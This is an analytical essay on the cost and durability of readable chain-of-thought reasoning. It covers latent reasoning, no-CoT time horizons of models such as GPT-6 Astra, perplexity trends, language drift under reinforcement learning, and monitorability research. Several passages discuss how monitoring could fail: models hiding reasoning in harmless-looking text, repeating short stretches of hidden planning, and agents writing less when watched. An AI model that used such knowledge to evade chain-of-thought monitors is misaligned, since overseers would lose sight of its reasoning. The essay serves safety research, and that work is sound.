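Text has an advantage on problems that need randomness. A model can choose its tokens at random, so it can write out random examples and use them to estimate a total, such as the number of ways to colour a network without giving neighbours the same colour. For some counting problems, the only known efficient methods use randomness. If no efficient method without randomness exists, text can produce good estimates in a reasonable number of steps and latent reasoning can't. This depends on the paper's assumption that nothing random happens between the tokens of a latent model's answer. Developers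 could presumably remove this limit by feeding random numbers into the latent reasoning loop.

### Why the cost may grow with difficulty

A task may require s serial steps, but it doesn't fix the number of tokens per step. If a readable step takes r tokens and the best unreadable one takes a, readability adds s × (r − a) tokens. In the four-step arithmetic problem, r is 6 and a could be 1, so readability would add 20 tokens. With 1,000 such steps, it would add 5,000. At 0.001 cents per token, the extra tokens would cost 0.02 cents for four steps and 5 cents for 1,000.

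The readable version is six times as long in both cases, so readability accounts for the same share of the computing bill on an easy task as on a hard one. The cost therefore doesn't disappear once the model has to write anyway. The amount of money does differ between the tasks, and whether 5 cents matters depends on the value of the answer.

Search could also increase the share. Suppose every place in a network leads to two new ones, and the model can't predict which is better.

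| Forks before the goal | Places a text model may have to list | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 5 | 62 | 5 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 10 |

These figures are the best case for latent reasoning. A text model that guesses well which branch to try lists far fewer places. The vector's capacity is also limited. Recording whether the search has reached each of 2,046 places takes about 2,046 bits, nearly all that Kuratov and colleagues could store in one vector of Llama-3.2-1B, so a search with one or two more forks would no longer fit.

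### What discrete tokens are good for

A limited set of tokens also helps accuracy. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, use this to explain why Coconut does worse than text on school arithmetic. Suppose a model's internal vector represents 36.2 when the correct value is 36. Writing "36" removes the error before the next pass. If the model passes on the vector instead, subtracting 4 gives 32.2 rather than 32, and later errors add to this one.

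In their model, every step adds a random error and multiplies the error from earlier steps by at most L. After M steps, the expected squared error is at most (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) times that of a single step.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 50 | about 65,600 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that errors build up even in a stable model, but their formula only partly supports this, since the error soon levels off when L is below 1. Their corresponding theorem for text covers only errors too small to change the chosen token. With a larger error, the model writes a wrong number, and the following steps build on it.

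Rounding doesn't require words either. The filter in the proof by Zhu and colleagues has the same effect, because it removes entries with small values after every round. A latent model could learn such a filter, though training may not produce one.

A mixture of text and latent reasoning might be enough. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the most important fifth of the tokens in each step of written solutions and trained models to do the rest in vectors. On small models, this was more accurate than fully latent methods at similar lengths. Arithmetic seems to benefit from a few exact written values, but that isn't a reason to write full sentences.

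Models that reason in continuous thoughts are also hard to train. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut from questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model that answers immediately. It learned to reason only when they started from written solutions and replaced them with continuous thoughts one step at a time. Zou and colleagues prove, within their theoretical model, that training fails without such a gradual transition. Arike adds that researchers have struggled for 30 years with unstable training in networks that feed their own output back in.

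The advantage of text in training may be shrinking, because it is greatest in pretraining, which may now take a smaller share of the computation. According to Arike, AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later stages, but xAI appears to have used equal amounts for its model Grok 4.

In 2025, Arike could still object that nobody had made latent reasoning work in a large model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) discussed a report by The Information that OpenAI had built Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra loops its layers but still has to write out its reasoning on complex tasks.

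## How much reasoning current models still have to write out

Both sides accept that today's models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A third view is that keeping this reasoning readable is only a small disadvantage now, but the disadvantage will grow as models learn to do more without writing.

Work from OpenAI, Redwood Research and AISI supports this view, although it is about monitoring rather than the cost of readable reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. At AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

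In the invented hard task from the cost formula, a direct answer was right only 5% of the time. If a newer model's direct answer were right 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the cost of readable reasoning would rise.

| Method | Tokens | Net value, older model | Net value, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10 | 4.99 cents | 89.99 cents |
| Unreadable shorthand | 1,000 | 89.00 cents | 89.00 cents |
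| Readable steps | 2,000 | 88.00 cents | 88.00 cents |

Rule (a) requires that whatever the model writes be readable. It costs 1 cent for the older model and nothing for the newer one, whose best method is to answer directly. But a direct answer leaves no steps to read, so anyone who wants to see them has to add rule (b), which requires the model to write out its reasoning. Together the two rules cost 1.99 cents for the newer model, about twice what rule (a) costs for the older one.

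A direct answer can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. It beats readable steps when

chance of a correct direct answer > chance of a correct written answer − (price of the extra tokens ÷ value of a correct answer).

The 1,990 extra tokens in the example cost 1.99 cents. If a correct answer is worth 100 cents, writing out the reasoning is worthwhile until the model is right about 88% of the time without it. If a correct answer is worth 5 cents, that threshold falls to about 50%. How much written reasoning is necessary therefore depends on the value of a correct answer as well as on the model.

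### Measuring a no-CoT time horizon

The most systematic measurements come from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, a project by Redwood Research and several partners. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related topics, such as hiding messages in text.

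They proceeded in four steps:

1. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the model from writing anything before its answer.
2. They estimated how long a person would need for each question with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, they relied on estimates by the model Claude Opus 4.7, which had seen examples of human times.
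3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the logarithm of the human time rises.
4. They read off the time at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and a sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

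Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens, which is closer to what a readability rule costs. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and took the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. On this scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571). At the example price of 0.001 cents per token, skipping 1,500 tokens saves 1.5 cents on a question.

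Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they might do better with practice. A model could also hide reasoning in harmless-looking text, which the tests would miss. On the other hand, some questions test factual recall, and a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to reason.

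### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, the trend appeared to break when AISI measured GPT-6 Astra at 40-minute competition problems, compared with 6-minute problems for earlier models. Going from 6 to 40 minutes takes 2.7 doublings, which would take 2.8 years at the rate Ward and colleagues measured, and 15 months even at the fast end of their interval.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks from the earlier project. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, so those ten no longer showed where its ability ends. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers was very flat and gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had no upper limit.

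To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The two fitted curves imply these chances of success, after correcting for lucky guesses:

| Human working time | Real benchmarks only | With ten imaginary benchmarks |
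|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 19 minutes | 64% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 42% | 14% |

The curves nearly agree on one-minute tasks but differ by a factor of three on tasks that take a working day, where the estimate depends mostly on the assumption. One reader objected that the data don't show Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail longer versions of them. Those results are a good reason to expect some failures, but they only weakly support assuming a score of zero on all ten tasks.

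The task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time depends much less on the assumption. It is 1 minute on the real benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones. Anyone who needs answers to be right at least 80% of the time still needs the model to reason in writing on many tasks that take a person only a few minutes.

The pooled horizons don't clearly establish a jump, because the interval for GPT-5.5, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, contains nearly the whole interval for Astra. Comparing the two models on the same benchmarks gives better evidence. Without writing any reasoning, they scored as follows:

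| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. So models can now do considerably more without writing out their reasoning, though the exact gain in minutes is unknown.

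### What a minute of human work means for a model

A single figure in minutes also hides large differences between kinds of task. The researchers calculated separate horizons for 16 benchmarks on which Astra's success rate was not close to 0% or 100%.

| Task | Astra's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |
| Crosswords | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
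| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 2.6 hours | 1.7 to 4.8 hours |

The median of the 16 is only 2 to 3 minutes, though this figure is too low because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered. The result for competition mathematics is compatible with AISI's 40 minutes, which also came from mathematics problems. AISI's figure doesn't mean that Astra can do 40 minutes of every kind of work without writing.

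Part of the explanation is probably that the time a person takes on a task depends on all the work in it, while a forward pass limits only the work that must be done in sequence. A person may need hours to read a long record of actions, but a transformer processes all of its tokens in parallel. A KenKen puzzle contains little to read, but each number a solver enters restricts the next, and a wrong guess means going back.

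Multi-hop questions, which require several facts one after another, show the limits of sequential work more directly. In one informal test, a researcher asked Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 24 of these and similar questions, at least 20 times each, and told the models to answer immediately. One question was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the English name of the grain used to make sake. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol never did.

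A longer question starts from a city. The model has to find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The researcher added steps by describing the city less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
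| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The researcher estimates that a person who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes. Astra can solve some 40-minute mathematics problems but usually fails at the last version of this question. Both models also failed all 20 attempts to decode a short message from a worked example.

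Test problems in Astra's training data can't explain all of its improvement over Sol, because Astra was also far better on questions that the researcher had just made up. The researcher had suspected leaked problems at first, since by OpenAI's account Astra's computation is not much deeper than GPT-4's. Leaks could still explain part of the result in mathematics. A model may also have learned a combination of two facts as a single fact, in which case the number of hops overstates how much reasoning it did.

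### More computation without more reasoning

Some of the benefit of writing doesn't come from the content of the text. The researchers who tested Astra on the benchmarks also added meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the end of some questions. On competition mathematics, 500 tokens of this filler raised accuracy from 77% to about 90%, although Astra still wrote no reasoning.

The counting adds only parallel computation, like the meaningless dots that Hao and colleagues mention. So some of the problems that seemed to require written reasoning from Astra needed only more parallel computation. But filler made almost no difference on several other benchmarks and lowered accuracy on one.

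This weakens the link between having to produce tokens and having to show one's reasoning. If a developer trained a model to count before answering, the user would pay for tokens that were all readable but gave a monitor no information about the model's reasoning. Rule (b) would have to require actual reasoning steps, which are harder to check for than text.

### Why models need to write less

OpenAI's study of how training affects monitorability finds that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Base models have had only pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, and lower values mean better prediction.

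Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

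Pretraining plausibly helps models answer directly. Texts often leave out the working, so a result may immediately follow the question. To predict that result well, a model must calculate it within one forward pass. Pretraining therefore rewards models for doing more computation in each pass, even if nobody intends to make their reasoning less visible.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link, in a post of 5 December on the forum LessWrong. The post reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It also argues that architecture can add to the effect, citing Astra's reported looped design, which Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes.

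*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped models overall were not substantially less monitorable than ordinary models of the same size or depth. It tested whether models mention a decisive clue in their written reasoning after being told to conceal it. However, when a small looped model ran its loop eight times instead of four, the rate at which it mentioned the clue on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. On some other tasks the change was weaker or followed a different pattern.

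Perplexity may also explain why the trend broke when it did. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. During the flat period, OpenAI's progress came mostly from training after pretraining and from models that reason in writing. Ward and colleagues likewise attribute most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If better pretraining is what shortens the text models need to write, a doubling time based largely on those years will underestimate progress when pretraining improves quickly.

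The evidence for this is still only a correlation, and newer models are better in many ways at once. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how software splits it into tokens, which makes comparisons between companies difficult. thezvi mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

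If the link is causal, keeping written reasoning necessary would require a company to hold back improvements in pretraining that make its models better at almost everything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar for safety. AI companies would agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they had better ways to monitor their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks a wave of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

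### Tasks that still depend on text

As the no-CoT horizon rises, models stop needing written reasoning for the shortest tasks. But models that reason in writing can also take on longer tasks, which adds to the tasks that need it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the horizon without it. If both trends continued, the ratio between the two horizons would double roughly once a year. This comparison is rough because the two measurements used different tasks and Astra's jump may have narrowed the gap.

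Tasks that take hours or days are unlikely to fit into one pass soon, but a model might still write much less during them. If a model could complete each 3-minute stretch of an eight-hour task without writing and then note the result, it would write 160 notes. If it could do the same with 40-minute stretches, it would write 12.

For long tasks, a model's 50% horizon greatly exaggerates how much writing it can leave out. A model that succeeds half the time on each of 12 stretches gets through all of them about once in 4,000 attempts, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes. To get through all 12 nine times in ten, it needs to succeed on each one more than 99% of the time. Astra's 80% horizon is only about a twelfth of its 50% horizon, so at 99% the stretches would have to be much shorter still.

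Monitoring depends on whether a model needs to write out the dangerous part of its reasoning. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of human reasoning may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. A commenter on the Astra estimate added that an agent can repeat short stretches of hidden planning any number of times during a long task. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

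Models may also write less without becoming more capable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. Some of their usual text may therefore have been unnecessary, but confirming this would require comparing their results with and without it.

### How to find out how fast this is changing

Longer tasks are the most urgent need, because part of the existing test suite can no longer measure Astra's limits. A new suite would need many tasks that take more than two hours, timed on real people. The questions would have to be new or secret to rule out memorised answers. Testers should also report results for each kind of task separately, since users can learn little about KenKen or sabotage detection from an average of the two.

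To find out which reasoning is necessary, researchers would have to give every model the same questions with and without room to write, and record the accuracy and token count each time. The results would show when a direct answer is the better choice, given the value of the answer. A third run with filler tokens would separate the benefit of writing down results from the benefit of extra computation. Repeating the tests on each new model would show a trend without relying on hypothetical benchmarks.

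Some of the data needed to explain the trend can come only from AI companies. draganover calls on all the leading ones to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to calculate the hidden serial computation that Redwood wants companies to disclose. The measure is based on the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token.

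That number applies to a model as the company currently runs it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that Astra might have an adjustable depth that OpenAI has set low but could easily raise. He asks whether a little further training would let the model use more repetitions well. If so, Astra could have to write out less of its reasoning without OpenAI training a new base model.

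## Whether reasoning that must be written stays readable by itself

A model that has to write out its reasoning doesn't have to use plain language. If it does anyway, rule (a), which requires whatever it writes to be readable, involves no sacrifice. If training makes its writing depart from ordinary usage, developers have to work to keep it readable, which may reduce accuracy or require extra training. The argument that readability requires little sacrifice assumes the first possibility in its third premise, that models trained on human text reason in human language.

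Language drift, in which a model's writing moves away from ordinary human usage, can be mild. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and translate it as "Only owners can merge". A programmer can follow the original, though the plain version is shorter. In severe cases, the text stops making sense. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found a passage of reasoning about code that contains the line "Ear illusions."

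Drift can also change what words refer to while leaving the grammar intact, which is harder to notice. One small model that Sullivan and Koller trained confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

### How rewards for answers change the text

When a model learns by copying worked solutions, strange wording counts as an error because it differs from the text the model should reproduce. Reinforcement learning removes that check. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely used version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of the reasoning model of that name:

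1. The model attempts each question 16 times.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Step 3 gives each correct attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. That score applies to the whole attempt, so a garbled sentence in a correct solution gets the same 1.73 as a clear one. Garbled wording can spread because it helps the model, or because it occurs in attempts that succeed for other reasons.

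DeepSeek's procedure also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times during the 10,400 steps of one training run. Such a penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to human language.

Other pressures can affect the reasoning by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several that other researchers have identified, including graders that unintentionally see the chain of thought. Because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, habits that training rewards in the answer may also spread to the reasoning.

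Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model on final answers alone sets no upper limit on how far its written reasoning can drift from ordinary language, whereas training it to copy a fixed set of solutions does limit the drift. The proof shows that drift is possible, but they don't take it to mean that every training run will produce it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model's starting point, which would favour ordinary language.

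### What DeepSeek gave up for one language

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages in the base model's training data.

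For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a chain with 5% foreign words loses 0.05. Mixing languages to that extent still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The reward therefore mainly discourages switches that bring little benefit, which may be one reason why it reduces accuracy so little.

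DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model increasingly mixed languages without the reward. Adding it kept the language consistent, with comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower programming scores. This is the most direct evidence of how much performance a model loses when training stops its reasoning from drifting, and the loss was small. But the reward only counts words in the right language, so nonsense written in English would get full marks.

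The full-sized models give a less clear picture. The table shows R1-Zero and three stages in the making of R1, with scores in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after reinforcement with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
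| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and programming, but scored 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points lower on the science questions. Those losses could be a lasting effect of making the reasoning readable, or they could equally come from DeepSeek's other changes, such as training R1 on general writing tasks and human preferences.

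### Forcing a model to reason in Chinese

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured a larger loss. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on Chinese and English versions of 500 mathematics problems. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese versions. An earlier Alibaba model of the same size, trained without this kind of reinforcement learning, did so in 8.8%.

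The researchers then blocked all English words while the model answered the Chinese questions, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches between languages plausibly help because one language has a shorter or more exact term. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.

On fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, by contrast, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers think it reasons better in Chinese on such questions but switches to English out of habit. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that language mixing hurt a smaller model's performance on logic puzzles.

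The model's own mixture could therefore be improved. Li, Xin and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a switch would help, and used it to block harmful switches and force useful ones. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 points on the exam questions, though both gains varied considerably between repetitions. This guided mixture is also one of the forbidden methods in the cost formula.

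Still, a readability rule would probably reduce accuracy by less than 5.6 points. The model had not been trained under the restriction, and the researchers acknowledge that blocking words may itself reduce accuracy. DeepSeek's smaller model could adapt during training and lost much less. Rule (a) also doesn't need to forbid mixing languages, because a bilingual person or a multilingual monitor can read both.

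The rule's effect also depends on which language it requires. On the English versions of the problems, the model switched languages in only 3 of 500 answers (0.6%), so blocking Chinese could have changed at most those three.

### Nonsense that the model seems to use

Reasoning that mixes languages still consists of real words, but Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found apparently meaningless passages within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. Sullivan and Koller report that removing these passages considerably reduced performance, and they conclude that the model can use text that people can't read.

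Deleting a garbled passage is a poor way to measure what a model loses by having to reason readably, however, because it compares garbled text with no text, while a readability rule would replace the garbled text with plain text. To see how much this difference matters, suppose a model answers one question 100 times, and half of its reasoning chains contain a garbled passage while the other half are entirely plain.

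| Chains | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely plain | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| With a garbled passage | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| The same garbled chains with the passage deleted | 50 | 20 (40%) |

Deleting the garbled passages halves the accuracy, so the model does use them. Yet readability and accuracy are unrelated across the original 100 chains, and a rule that allowed only readable chains would not lower accuracy. The garbled passages might stand for a step that the readable chains express in words, or they might only add forward passes, like the counting that helped GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics.

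A better test is to sample many chains of thought for the same question and compare how often the garbled and readable ones are correct. If the garbled ones were correct more often, a readability rule would reduce accuracy. The chains must answer the same question because models might write more garbled text on hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The test would only describe the model as it is, not how it could have turned out with different training.

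### Drift when the task is new

Sullivan and Koller suspected that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. They trained three small base models on the school word problems of GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning on final answers or by copying worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times, for a total of 30 training runs.

To measure readability, they gave three other small models the first part of a chain, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The last column compares the two training methods on this test. A negative number means the chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

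| Model | Correct before training (rough count) | Correct after reinforcement | Correct after copying solutions | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of generating another question, and its chains stayed about as readable as its copy-trained counterpart's. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their chains became harder to follow. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

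The models' reasoning also drifted in different directions. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement runs had more trouble reading each other's chains than models that had copied solutions did. A company therefore can't assume that another model with the same training will be a good monitor.

This result complicates the argument about hard tasks, because the hard, unfamiliar tasks on which a model most needs to write may also be the ones on which its writing drifts most. But the experiment covers only three small models and one set of school problems, and Sullivan and Koller say the drift was milder than in some frontier models.

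The experiment also gives no evidence that unreadable text made the models more accurate. For Llama and Gemma, copying worked solutions produced clearer reasoning and better answers. Developers can't do the same at the frontier, because nobody has enough worked solutions to copy there.

Other measurements of drift are small. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone lowered readability ratings, which another language model gave, by an average of 2.1 points compared with the original model. Training the model to make its reasoning match how it reached its answers raised the ratings by 1.5 points.

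### A proof that limiting drift limits reward

Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that preventing drift must harm performance. Their definition of drift covers more than readability, so it doesn't follow that rule (a) always harms performance.

They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

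drift = sum over all texts of P × ln(P ÷ Q),

where P is the probability that a person would write a text and Q is the probability that the model would. Each text includes the final answer as well as the reasoning, and the result is averaged over questions.

Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model copies their solutions word for word but picks a wrong one less than 10% of the time.

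| Share of wrong solutions the model picks | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Drift grows without limit as the mistakes disappear, even though a person wrote every word. The theorem therefore proves that a model can't get the highest possible reward while making as many mistakes as people do, but not that its writing has to be unreadable.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that people mostly write wrong reasoning on problems they can't solve. If a model wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words would have to mean something different. But the model could write correct reasoning in ordinary words, as a mathematician does when solving a problem no one else could solve. Such reasoning would be rare in human writing but still easy enough to read. The experiments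 didn't test this theorem.

### When training helps without anyone asking

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor early in training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of tasks to see when this happens. They used hints to influence the models' answers and had another model look for that influence in the chains of thought.

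Their main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The table shows the two models' average change in score, first up to its best value in the first 300 training steps and then from that value onward.

| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
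| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The improvement in monitorability depended on the training data. Models generally became better at their tasks as training went on, but task performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the correlation was positive in some areas and negative in others. Developers therefore can't count on more capable models being easier to monitor.

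Harder problems also reduced the benefit. After 400 training steps, the smaller model's score averaged 0.39 on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 on hard ones. Allowing longer answers during training lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model rarely finds correct solutions to hard problems, so training can't produce consistent ways of reasoning.

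These scores are only indirect evidence of readability, because they depend on whether a chain reveals the hint's influence. The researchers found that better scores were associated with more attention to the question, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. They warn that a model could therefore look easy to monitor even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage with little effort. When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction-following tasks, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. But training only on such tasks substantially reduced the smaller model's performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models directly for monitorability helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, even when the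 models' monitorability had not deteriorated beforehand.

### A lasting loss or a one-off training cost

Whether readability requires extra training or permanently lowers accuracy matters a great deal, because training is paid for once while lower accuracy reduces the average value of every answer. DeepSeek estimates that R1 cost about $92,000 in computing beyond R1-Zero, including the preparation of examples. Even if all of that had gone into readability, the expense would be less than 0.01 cents per answer over a billion answers. Losing 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on a task worth 100 cents would cost an average of 5.6 cents per answer.

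For familiar kinds of tasks, the evidence suggests that training a model to keep its reasoning readable lowers its performance only slightly. Under the language reward, DeepSeek's smaller model kept its mathematics scores but did slightly worse in programming, and DeepSeek didn't report whether longer training would have removed that loss. Qwen showed almost no drift to correct.

The question is still open for new and very hard tasks. Drift seems more likely there, and none of these experiments compares a readable version of a frontier model with an unrestricted one. The 5.6 points are not a reliable estimate of the likely loss, because they come from a restriction that the model never had a chance to learn. DeepSeek's result for a 7-billion-parameter model may also not carry over to R1, which is almost 100 times as large, let alone to today's models.

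A pair of training runs at frontier scale would show whether reasoning that must be written stays readable by itself. Both would start from the same model and use the same questions and amount of computing. One would reward only correct answers, and the other would also reward readable reasoning. The invented figures below show two possible results.

| Training compute | Accuracy without a readability reward | With the reward, if the cost is temporary | With the reward, if the loss is lasting |
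|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 units | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| 4 units | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| 8 units | 80% | 80% | 72% |

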